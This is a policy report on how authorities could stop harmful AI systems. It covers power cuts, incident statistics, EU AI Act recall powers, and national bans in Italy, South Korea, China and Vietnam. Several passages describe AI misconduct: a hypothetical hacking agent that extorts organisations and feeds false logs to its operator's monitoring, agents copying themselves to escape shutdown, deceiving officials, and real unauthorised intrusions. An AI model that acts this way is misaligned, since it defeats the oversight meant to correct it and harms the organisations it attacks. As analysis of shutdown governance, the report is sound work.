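When a model is downloaded, control of the first and fourth points in Perez's list passes from the developer to whoever runs the copy. An authority then has to find the machines running it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study, points out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The places that could host a copy are therefore more numerous, smaller and harder to notice than those that could have trained the original.

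Authorities could order the platforms that distribute open models, including Hugging Face, to remove one. This would slow its spread, but existing copies would keep working. Perez found no instrument that addresses those platforms. Orders to delete a model work only against a holder whom the authorities can identify. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, the company behind a photo storage app, to delete face-recognition models trained on users' pictures without proper consent. The commission had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had complied. Outsiders can hardly verify such a deletion, because weights are quick to copy and further training can make a copy hard to recognise. Anonymous users scattered across many countries would also have much less to lose by lying than Everalbum did.

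In an emergency involving an agent that runs on downloaded weights, the banks, mail providers and cloud companies it uses may be able to do more than its developer. They can refuse the agent's requests without knowing where it runs, as Hugging Face did, but each protects only its own systems.

### Cutting the electricity

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues concluded that American authorities could not quickly and lawfully unplug an AI system that nobody can control, though people who worry about such systems often take comfort in the thought that someone could. Their study covered only US law and the facilities where models run for users.

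They place a power cut last in a series of six responses because it is the least precise and the most costly. The first five are monitoring the system, voluntarily revoking its credentials or network access, having the developer shut down the model, having the data centre's operator shut down the facility, and forcing network companies to disconnect it. A power cut matters only if all five have failed.

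The study concentrates on a middle-range scenario, in which a moderately dangerous system runs on hardware that investigators can identify, because officials might ignore the legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake. In this scenario, a mid-sized firm has licensed the weights of a leading closed model, adapted them for commercial hacking, and runs the agent on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments that it disguises as consulting fees. It also gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

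The developer cannot shut this agent down, because the licence gives it no control over the adapted model or the hardware. Nobody can revoke all the agent's credentials, because it has created new ones and there is no complete list. The data centre's operator could switch off the machines, but might be unwilling or impossible to reach. To isolate the building, an authority would have to find every network company that serves it, and a single missed connection would leave the agent online. Colgan and colleagues add that a capable system could cause such failures deliberately, for instance by deceiving the people who would order the shutdown.

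American electricity law offers little help at that point. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules do not anticipate an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, or computing in one building that endangers people thousands of miles away. If the companies will not act voluntarily, it concludes, the realistic legal route is through the courts, and cutting power from the grid is at best a weak backstop. A judge could order the data centre's operator to shut down, but the agent might copy itself elsewhere during the proceedings. According to the study, unplugging probably will not work against any agent that can move faster than the authorities can detect it and obtain an order.

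Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding where the agent is physically running, backup power at the site, and several unsettled questions about which institution has the legal authority to act. In two recent events, data centres that had lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Gottlieb reports in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* that after a fire at an electrical substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, in the summer of 2025, data centres in the area used backup power for several days.

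The US government has relied on this ability. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to switch to their backup generators so that households could have more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). The department considered it a success when a data centre left the grid and carried on computing, but the same outcome would be a failure in an emergency involving a rogue agent.

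An order to the data centre's operator would be more useful than one to the utility, because the operator can also switch off the generators and could spare other tenants by shutting down only the racks that the agent uses. But the operator earns money from keeping its machines on, and may have powerful allies. In 2026 the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, brought a lawsuit that threatened the power source of Colossus 2, a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Scientific American reports that the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. That dispute did not involve a rogue system, but if officials asked a judge to cut the power in an emergency, the judge could expect similar arguments from the owner.

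### What happened in 1,213 recorded incidents

Perez's coding of past incidents is the best available evidence on what is missing when nobody stops a harmful AI system. Perez used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, which a non-profit maintains, so the study does not include the Hugging Face intrusion. Perez developed the coding rules on 80 of the database's 1,480 incidents, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex separately code the other 1,400. Where the two models disagreed, Perez applied a procedure set in advance. Removing 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part left 1,213.

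The count of 972 incidents in which nobody stopped the system, about 80 percent, uses a strict definition of a stop that excludes withdrawing a system after the harm is complete. In 2016, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but under Perez's rules the incident still counts as one without a stop. The 80 percent figure is therefore high partly because many harms are over quickly. The database also probably misses many successful stops, since a harm that someone quietly prevents rarely makes the news.

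In the 241 incidents where the system was stopped, institutions were behind most of the stops. Companies withdrew their own products in 76 cases, agencies or other executive authorities ordered a stop in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. An automatic cutoff inside the system, the closest thing to a literal kill switch, stopped it in only 32.

Perez then asked what could have stopped the other 972. In 340 cases, someone had a way to stop the system and did not use it. In the remaining 632, a way to stop it was possible in principle but did not exist. The technology would have allowed a stop in 506 of these, but nobody had the legal authority to order one or a duty to carry it out. The other 126 lacked the technology. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is one of the 506. A court could stop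 using it without any new engineering. Critics documented its errors and racial skew for years, but no institution had the job of reviewing and suspending it.

The split between 506 and 126 is less reliable than it appears. The two models' codings of what had stopped a system matched in about 80 percent of incidents, but their codings of whether a stop was feasible matched in only about 60 percent. There is no agreement figure for the finer judgement of whether a gap was legal or technical. Perez also checked 24 of the harder cases in which the models' codings matched, and changed the coding in five.

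The rule for coding deepfakes and other AI-generated content on platforms has a particularly large influence. Perez classed harm from this content as a legal gap, reasoning that victims mainly lacked a legal duty on someone to act and a remedy that worked across borders. But Perez also acknowledges in the coding rules that platforms cannot reliably screen out such content in advance, which is a technical limit. Someone who gave that limit more weight would reclassify many of these cases as technical gaps. Moving 190 cases would make the two groups equal. Informational harms, the category that includes much of this content, account for 236 of the 506 legal gaps, so a different rule for deepfakes could conceivably remove the legal majority.

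The rule has much less effect on physical harm. Legal authority was the missing element in only 20 percent of the physical cases, compared with 92 percent of the economic, 90 percent of the societal and 83 percent of the informational cases. It was also the missing element in only 14 percent of cases with systems that act over several steps with little supervision, compared with 87 percent of cases with non-agentic systems, which mostly return an answer for a person to use.

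Speed probably explains most of this difference. A fake video can circulate for months, and a platform could remove it at any time if the law required it to. When a car is about to hit a lorry, no court or agency can act in the second or two left, so the car itself has to detect the danger and stop. In a fatal crash in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from the bright sky behind it. A legal power to halt the car would have been useless at that moment, although a regulator could have required better sensors beforehand.

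These results are weaker evidence about software agents like OpenAI's than the word "agentic" suggests. Only 30 agentic cases lacked the technology for a stop, and 23 of those involved vehicles or robots, while six involved software agents. A payment agent may also act within seconds, but a bank can often hold a transfer, which isn't possible with a collision. Perez also warns that the coding of autonomy was among the least reliable parts of the study.

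Agentic systems were stopped more often than simpler ones, in 32 percent of incidents compared with 18 percent. In the 82 agentic incidents without a stop, the technology to stop the system was missing in 30 and the legal authority in five. In the other 47, someone had a way to stop the system but did not use it, much as OpenAI's staff let their test continue on 27 June.

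## The European Union's power to restrict, withdraw and recall AI systems

The largest gap in Perez's incident data was the lack of legal authority to stop a harmful system. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that binds all 27 member states, gives public bodies that authority. National regulators can take a risky AI system off their own markets, and that decision can then extend to every other member state. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a separate power over general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

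A restriction limits the supply of an AI system on the EU market. A withdrawal ends its supply to new customers. A recall also covers existing customers, whose systems are returned to the provider or disabled. The provider can still sell the system outside the EU, so these measures are mostly interoperability cutoffs, although an urgent recall would work much like an emergency suspension within the EU.

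### How a national restriction spreads

The procedure comes from EU product-safety law, which national inspectors have long used to remove dangerous toys and machines from sale. Suppose a Canadian company launches software in January 2028 that ranks job applicants, and Portuguese officials suspect it marks down women who have taken maternity leave. Each country has a market surveillance authority that inspects products on sale. Under Article 79 of the Act, this authority must evaluate an AI system once it has sufficient reason to think the system threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

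Suppose the Portuguese authority concludes on Monday 6 March that the software breaks the Act's rules. It must then order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the software, and can give it at most 15 working days, until 27 March. If the fault extends beyond Portugal, the authority must also inform the Commission and the other member states, and the company must correct the software everywhere it sells it in the EU. A cooperative company would therefore end the problem across the EU within three weeks, before any other government had to act.

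If the company does nothing, the authority bans or recalls the software in Portugal and notifies the Commission and the other states' authorities, say on 28 March. The notice must cover the fault, the supply chain, the length of the ban and the company's arguments. The recipients then have three months, until 28 June, to object. If none does, the ban counts as justified and the other authorities must restrict the software too.

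If the Irish authority objects, Article 81 requires the Commission to consult Portugal and the company and decide by 28 September. If the Commission upholds the ban, every member state has to take "appropriate restrictive measures". If it rejects the ban, Portugal has to lift it. Shorter periods apply to practices that the Act prohibits outright.

| Step | Who acts | Usual time limit | Limit for a prohibited practice |
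|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the system | National authority | None | None |
| Correcting, withdrawing or recalling it | Provider or other operator | 15 working days at most | 15 working days at most |
| Restricting it nationally and notifying other states | National authority | Notice "without undue delay" | Notice "without undue delay" |
| Objecting | Other national authorities or the Commission | Three months from the notice | 30 days from the notice |
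| Deciding a disputed case | Commission | Six months from the notice | 60 days from the notice |
| Restricting it in the other states | All other national authorities | "Without undue delay" | "Without undue delay" |

No government can veto the ban. Ireland's objection sends the case to the Commission, and Portugal's ban stays in force in the meantime. Governments that do not object are treated as consenting, so the ban also binds those that never looked at the case. Member states could accept this because they already had a common executive and a common court whose decisions bind them. Countries without such institutions would have to create them before copying the procedure. They would also do well to add a way for a company to put its software back on sale after repairing it, which neither article provides.

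Articles 80, 82 and 83 cover less typical cases. The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. Article 80 lets an authority overrule a provider that has wrongly classified its system as outside that category. Under Article 82, an authority can act against a high-risk system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous, and the Commission then decides whether the national measure was justified. Article 83 covers formal faults, such as a missing CE safety mark, which can also lead to a ban if the provider does not fix them.

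### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

The Commission can act against a general-purpose model without waiting for a member state. Under Article 93(1)(c), it may request a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a large-scale "systemic" risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

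Under Article 93, the Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Strangely, the article sets no such condition for removing the model altogether. EU judges would probably expect the Commission to show that milder measures were inadequate, but a provider cannot tell from the article what would get its model removed from the European market.

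Although the article uses the word "request", a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would exceed €9 billion, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The Commission cannot itself switch off a model, so enforcement depends on the provider choosing to comply rather than risk the fine.

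The Commission can gather its own evidence. In July 2026 it adopted Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which lets its evaluators demand a model's weights, access to the servers that host it, and every level of access the provider's own staff have. They can also make the provider turn off any logging that would record their tests. If a scientific panel of independent experts suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert". The alert can prompt an evaluation, but the panel cannot order a restriction.

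The July regulation also contains the closest thing in the EU's AI rules to an emergency suspension. Article 5(3) allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission can act on a prima facie finding, meaning that a breach looks likely on first examination. The article sets no time limit, whereas measures under the equivalent power in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, last for a specified period that the Commission may renew.

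It is also doubtful whether the Commission could give itself this power. It based the regulation on two provisions of the AI Act that let it write detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that lead to fines. An interim ban falls under neither provision, and Article 93 does not mention one. A provider that suddenly lost its European customers would probably challenge the ban in court on this ground.

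The AI Office now has stronger powers over some finished products. The European Parliament and the member states amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI". The amendment makes the AI Office solely responsible for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT, and for AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can restrict such a system itself after notifying the authorities of the countries concerned, and can impose penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day of non-compliance. A national authority can ask the AI Office to act, but may wait four months for an answer.

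### Providers outside the Union

The Act covers anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A Californian company therefore faces the same orders and fines as a French one. EU officials can't search its San Francisco offices, because their power to enter premises ends at the Union's borders, but they can cut off its access to European customers and pursue its European assets.

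That puts strong pressure on a company that sells access to a hosted model, but very little on an anonymous group that publishes model weights and has no business in Europe. The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance gives national authorities one more tool. If a product poses a serious risk and they have no other effective way to remove it, they can order internet companies to restrict access to the website or app that offers it. This would hinder new downloads but not the use of existing copies.

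### What applies in December 2026

The procedure in Articles 79 to 83 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus left it unchanged but postponed most of the rules that the procedure is meant to enforce. Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. No system has high-risk status until the article that defines the category applies, as a 2025 working paper from the Council of the EU explained, so the Portuguese authority could not bring its case today.

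Even after those dates, a high-risk system that was already on the market stays outside the Act unless its provider significantly changes the design. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Providers therefore have a reason to launch early and then change as little as possible.

For now, national authorities can use the procedure against prohibited practices and against risky systems that break the Act's transparency rules, according to a recital reproduced by the legal database Springlex. Since 2 December 2026 the prohibitions have included AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, where the provider intended this or failed to take adequate precautions. When such images appeared on the social network X, the Commission had to use a different law, the Digital Services Act, to open an investigation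 into X's Grok tool in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Many governments were also slow to prepare. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which national body would be their contact point.

The rules on general-purpose models are further along. Providers have had to follow them since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, but gives the date as 1 September.

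On 11 September, a journalist asked the European Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, no such measure by the Commission or any member state under the AI Act had become public, although national bodies, such as Italy's data-protection authority, had acted against chatbots under other laws. The Commission describes technical dialogue with providers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

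The July intrusion at Hugging Face may lie beyond those powers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews article, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed in October that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests covered the intrusion and another case, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Legal experts disputed whether the Act applied. A likely difficulty is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model's release, and OpenAI's agents were being tested. An order to withdraw a model from the market also has little effect if its developer has not yet put it there.

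### The right to be heard and to go to court

Article 18 of the 2019 regulation gives a company at least ten working days to respond before a national authority issues an order against it. The authority may skip this step if the matter is too urgent to wait, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the order. The authority must also state the exact grounds for any order and tell the company what remedies it has. Article 94 of the AI Act extends these rights to providers of general-purpose models. The US Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic would not have met this standard because it did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

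Before it can fine a provider, the Commission must also send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The draft described in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* allowed 14 days. The provider can then see the documents that the findings mention, except for other companies' business secrets. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally read the rest of the evidence without redactions if they keep it confidential.

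A provider has no access to the file on the day of an interim ban, because access begins only with the preliminary findings. Businesses that have built products on the model are worse off. If one of them complained about the provider, the Commission must hear its views before dropping the case, but the July regulation does not require it to hear the businesses that would lose the model.

A company can challenge a national order in that country's courts, which may refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice. Challenges to the Commission's decisions go to the EU's General Court. In the Kadi judgments, EU judges insisted on effective review even of sanctions that began in the UN Security Council. But review can be slow, and under the EU treaties a challenge does not suspend the decision.

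To win a suspension until judgment, the company has to show an arguable case and an urgent need to avoid serious and irreparable harm. The judge weighs this against the public interest. Lost revenue rarely counts as irreparable, because money can usually compensate for it. A large AI company would probably have to keep its system off the market until judgment, while a start-up facing bankruptcy would have a better argument for suspension.

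The word "request" in Article 93 creates another uncertainty. If the judges decided that a request was not a binding act, a provider could not challenge it directly and would have to disobey it, wait for a fine and contest the fine.

### Is a market power any use in an emergency?

Agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and no procedure that begins with an evaluation would have caught them in time. The 15 working days are a maximum, so an authority could give a company one day, but only after completing its evaluation. The longer periods delay a ban only outside the country that imposes it. In the other 26 member states, a defiant company could keep selling for six months unless the authorities there opened their own cases.

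The Commission's interim power over models is quicker in principle, but the Commission must first notice the danger. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company's blog post. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the AI Office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began. Christoph cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph also notes that none of the Commission's early cases under the Digital Services Act produced a fine within the first year.

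Regulators depend heavily on companies to report problems. Once Article 26(5) applies, a deployer with reason to think that a high-risk system presents a risk will have to stop using it and inform the provider and the authority. But the deployer judges whether it has such a reason, and a bank that has replaced its loan officers with a scoring system will be reluctant to conclude that it does. Providers also make the first decision about whether their systems are high-risk. The Omnibus reduced the information they have to register when they claim an exemption, although authorities can still ask for the full assessment. The Commission has opened channels for complaints from the public, business customers and whistleblowers, which give it some information that the companies have not selected.

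Article 14 will require high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. Perez objects that the article does not specify who may use the button, when they may use it, or what a safe state is. The article gives the button to the people who oversee the system, usually the deployer's staff, and gives public authorities no way to press it. To stop a system that a thousand firms use, an official has to get either the provider or all thousand firms to act.

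This is probably the right arrangement for most systems. A switch that officials in 27 countries could operate remotely would be a valuable target for hackers, and a nurse knows better than a distant inspector whether a machine can be stopped without harming the patient. Requiring providers and deployers to keep someone on call, and to carry out an official order within hours, would achieve more than giving the authorities such a switch.

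Market measures are better suited to slower harms. The hiring software does its damage over thousands of decisions, so a ban imposed after a month still prevents most of them. For economic and societal harms, Perez found that the missing element was mostly legal or institutional, and the Act helps to fill that gap. A market measure also stops the provider from selling the same faulty product to other customers, which a deployer's stop button cannot do.

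An EU restriction can also leave users outside the EU unaffected. If the Commission rather than the US government had acted against Fable in June, Anthropic could have kept serving hospitals in Canada and Japan. A company that wants its European customers back has a strong incentive to repair its product, and officials can negotiate the repair while the ban is in force. But when an agent does its damage in minutes, officials depend on safeguards the provider has already built in, and the Act will not require those for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

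## National orders against AI services in Italy, South Korea, China and Vietnam

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, stopped ChatGPT more than a year before the EU adopted its AI Act. It used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets national authorities limit or ban the processing of personal data. A chatbot has to process whatever its users type, so OpenAI could hardly obey such a ban without closing the service to people in Italy.

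### ChatGPT's four weeks offline in Italy

A bug in ChatGPT led to a data breach on 20 March 2023. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened its inquiry after reading about the bug in the press, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March its president signed an urgent order against OpenAI without convening the other three members. The Garante's rules allow this when there is no time for a meeting, but the order lapses unless the full board ratifies it within about a month. The board ratified it on 8 April.

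Beyond the bug, the Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people what it did with their data and, above all, had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models, according to La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia raccoglie illecitamente dati personali* (2023). The ban took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to respond, according to IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law. OpenAI blocked users in Italy and offered to cooperate.

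In a legal critique that Benedetto (2023) quoted on an Italian mailing list, Carlo Blengino complained that the order did not explain why the matter was too urgent for a board meeting. The objection is fair, because the breach was ten days old by then and OpenAI had been offering ChatGPT, with the same training data, since November.

The Garante handled the return of the service better. It met OpenAI's managers by video on 5 April, and six days later it issued nine conditions, which Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) sets out in full. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April. It had to publish an explanation of how it used personal data in training, and show users a privacy notice before they signed up. It had to let people in Italy object to the use of their data, and have false statements about them corrected or, where that was technically impossible, erased.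 OpenAI also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and to ask every user in Italy for their age.

The Garante agreed to suspend its ban from the day OpenAI met these seven conditions, and ChatGPT was available again in Italy by 28 April. None of the conditions required OpenAI to retrain or alter the model. OpenAI could resolve the complaint about its legal basis by naming a different one, and a twelve-year-old could pass the age check by giving a false age.

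The other two conditions fell due after the service could return. OpenAI had to run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites by 15 May and submit a plan for proper age verification by 31 May. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because it thought the company had never run the campaign. The Garante lost its strongest means of pressure once ChatGPT was back, but it would have been hard to justify blocking millions of users until the campaign had run.

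### The Court of Rome annuls the fine

The Garante also fined OpenAI for failing to report the breach, inform people properly, check users' ages and show that it had a legal basis before it began training. OpenAI challenged the decision in court, and in March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the whole amount. On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's ordinary court, annulled the Garante's entire decision.

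It did so because the Garante was no longer the right authority. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its only EU base in one member state answers mainly to that state's regulator for data processing that affects several countries. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary six days before the 2023 ban, and the Irish regulator recognised it as the company's EU base in February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements completed before that date. The judge found no legal basis for treating those infringements differently and held that, since the Garante had not yet reached a final decision, it should have passed the case to Ireland.

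The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken privacy law. It also did not review the 2023 ban, because OpenAI had challenged only the later decision. The ban took effect within a day, but three years later no judge had ruled on its main ground.

The judgment leaves national regulators some power to act in an emergency. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) notes that Article 66 of the GDPR still allows authorities other than the lead one to take urgent provisional measures. A provider with no recognised base in the EU can also face orders from any national authority. Opening an office in Dublin therefore protects a company from 26 separate investigations, but it can still face a sudden local ban.

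### What the ban did to its users

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares programmers in Italy, who suddenly lost ChatGPT under the ban, with programmers in Austria and France, who kept it. The study followed more than 8,000 GitHub users across the three countries. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, a drop of 1.2 percentage points from a base of 2.4%. Broader measures of output showed no clear change.

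*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), a larger study, then replaced that result. It covered over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and found no systematic fall in experienced developers' overall output, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and the quality of their work rose. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that these developers had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

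The study is weak evidence that a cutoff today would be harmless, because it covers four working days in 2023, when models made far more mistakes. Italian programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard.

Some Italians also looked for a way round the ban. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through another country, so that it reaches websites from a foreign address. On the first working day of the ban, Google's 100-point index of Italian searches about VPNs was 52 points higher than Kreitmeir and Raschky would have expected without the ban. The rise averaged about 21 points over the week. The number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, rose by almost a tenth.

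Neither measure shows how many people reached ChatGPT. But because of concerns about VPN use, *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, checked its results using only the ban's first week. Anyone in Italy who kept using ChatGPT through a VPN counts as cut off in the data, which makes the ban's effect look smaller than it was.

How much evasion matters depends on the purpose of the order. Italians who got around the privacy ban mostly put their own data at risk. If the Garante had been trying to keep a hacking tool from criminals, the people it most wanted to stop would have had the most reason to use a VPN.

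### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

On 29 January 2025 the Garante opened an inquiry into DeepSeek, a chatbot developed by two Chinese companies, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The "DeepSeek" Case and the Risks to Personal Data*. Its order against the companies is dated 30 January. Romano says the order was based on a privacy policy that fell short of the GDPR and on the storage of users' data in China, and describes the restriction as definitive, whereas the ban on ChatGPT had been provisional. However, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) shows that the Garante kept its inquiry open and reserved the right to decide otherwise at the end.

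The order applied to the service that the two companies ran, not to copies of DeepSeek's open-weight models on other firms' servers. This limit does little to weaken the order's privacy protection, because those copies can run without sending data to China.

South Korea chose a milder measure, suspending only new downloads of DeepSeek. The company admitted that it had neglected some of the country's privacy rules, and its app disappeared from the Korean versions of Apple's and Google's stores on the evening of 15 February 2025. The Personal Information Protection Commission announced the suspension two days later and said the app could return once the company had made improvements, according to Reuters' *New downloads of DeepSeek suspended in South Korea, data protection agency says* (2025). The Express Tribune's *South Korea halts new downloads of DeepSeek over privacy concerns* (2025) describes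 DeepSeek as having paused the downloads itself, so the withdrawal was at least partly negotiated.

Silicon UK's *South Korea Suspends DeepSeek From App Stores* notes that people who already had the app could keep using it and that anyone could open DeepSeek in a browser. The commission could only advise them not to enter personal information, even though existing users' data had prompted the concern. The suspension slowed the service's growth without disrupting anyone's work. Downloads resumed in late April 2025, after about ten weeks.

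### Powers written for AI in China, South Korea and Vietnam

Italy and South Korea used general privacy laws against AI chatbots. Perez has collected rules from China, South Korea and Vietnam that expressly allow officials to stop AI or similar digital services.

| Provision | Trigger | Who acts | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI measures (2023), Article 20 | A service from abroad breaks Chinese rules | The internet regulator, through other bodies | Take "technical measures and other necessary measures" |
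| China, same measures, Article 21 | A provider refuses to correct a breach, or the case is serious | The relevant regulators | Order the service suspended |
| South Korea, informatization law, Article 60 | Imminent harm to life or body | The head of any central government agency | Request an emergency shutdown |
| South Korea, AI law (2026), Article 40 | An investigation finds a breach | The science minister | Order the operator to end or correct the breach |
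| Vietnam, AI law (2026), Article 12 | A serious incident | The competent state agencies | Require suspension, recall or reassessment |
| Vietnam, same law, Article 35 | A risk of serious harm from a system already in use when the law took effect | The state AI authority | Request suspension or termination during a grace period |

China can enforce Article 20 of its measures without the foreign company's cooperation. The regulator notifies other Chinese bodies, which act within China, most obviously by blocking the service's internet addresses. PwC (2023) reads the article as covering irregular as well as illegal conduct by foreign services.

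Domestic providers usually get more warning. Where no other statute sets the penalty, the regulators first issue a warning, criticize the provider publicly and order it to correct the fault by a deadline. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or if the case is serious.

These rules mainly serve to control information. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it and correct the model, for instance by further training. Newer Chinese measures on chatbots that imitate people, in force since July 2026, are closer to safety rules. They require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the relevant records.

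Of these provisions, South Korea's Article 60 comes closest to a government power to shut down AI in an emergency. An official has to prove only that a shutdown is necessary to prevent imminent harm to someone's life or body, not that a company broke a rule. The official can issue the order to developers, service providers or organisations using the technology, and they must comply unless they have "good cause" not to. A privacy fault like DeepSeek's would not normally meet the imminent-harm test.

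Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because the law spreads it across the whole central government without creating an institution to exercise it. This arrangement has some merit, since the health ministry can act on a faulty medical system without first finding the right official in another agency. But two agencies could easily send conflicting requests, and the law does not require anyone to build the shutdown function in advance; the science minister may only recommend it. South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, mentions emergency shutdown only as a subject for research funding.

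Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, assigns responsibilities most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, while deployers and users must record and report the incident. The authorities can also order a suspension when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail to act.

The grounds for suspension are oddly broader for older systems. Systems already running in March 2026 have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Before that deadline, the authority can request their suspension based on a serious risk alone. Afterward, only Article 12 remains of the two powers in the table, and it requires an incident first. Vietnam would do well to make the preventive power permanent.

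### Seven binding instruments out of forty

Perez found a binding provision on stopping AI systems in seven instruments: the AI-specific laws discussed here (two sets of Chinese measures, two South Korean laws and Vietnam's law), the EU AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act. The Californian act has the narrowest trigger. If a licensee alters a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

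None of the seven is an international agreement, although the EU's binds 27 countries. The three international instruments in the survey are the Council of Europe's AI convention, the G7's code of conduct and the OECD's AI principles, and none of them contains a binding provision for stopping an AI system. The OECD's principles recommend mechanisms for overriding or safely decommissioning a system, but the principles have no legal force.

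The figure of seven in forty slightly understates how often the law provides for stopping AI systems. Perez counted thirteen American state statutes on companion chatbots separately, although they are very similar and none contains a stop provision. Counting them as one would make the figure seven in 28. Perez also excluded laws whose main purpose is not to govern AI, so the survey omits the privacy laws used against ChatGPT and DeepSeek and the export law used against Anthropic.

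The surveyed laws have more troubling gaps in what happens during and after a stop. Only the EU AI Act, South Korea's informatization law and Vietnam's law provide for halting a system in operation. The others mostly suspend a service or end someone's right to use it. No instrument sets the order in which operators should shut down a system's parts, and the only duty to preserve evidence is China's record-keeping requirement. No instrument specifies who may authorise a return to service or what proof is needed. The Garante's 2023 conditions show that a regulator can write terms for a return to service in under two weeks, including deadlines and a duty to report compliance. A more dangerous system would also need independent testing, which the Garante did not require.

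### How far one country's order reaches

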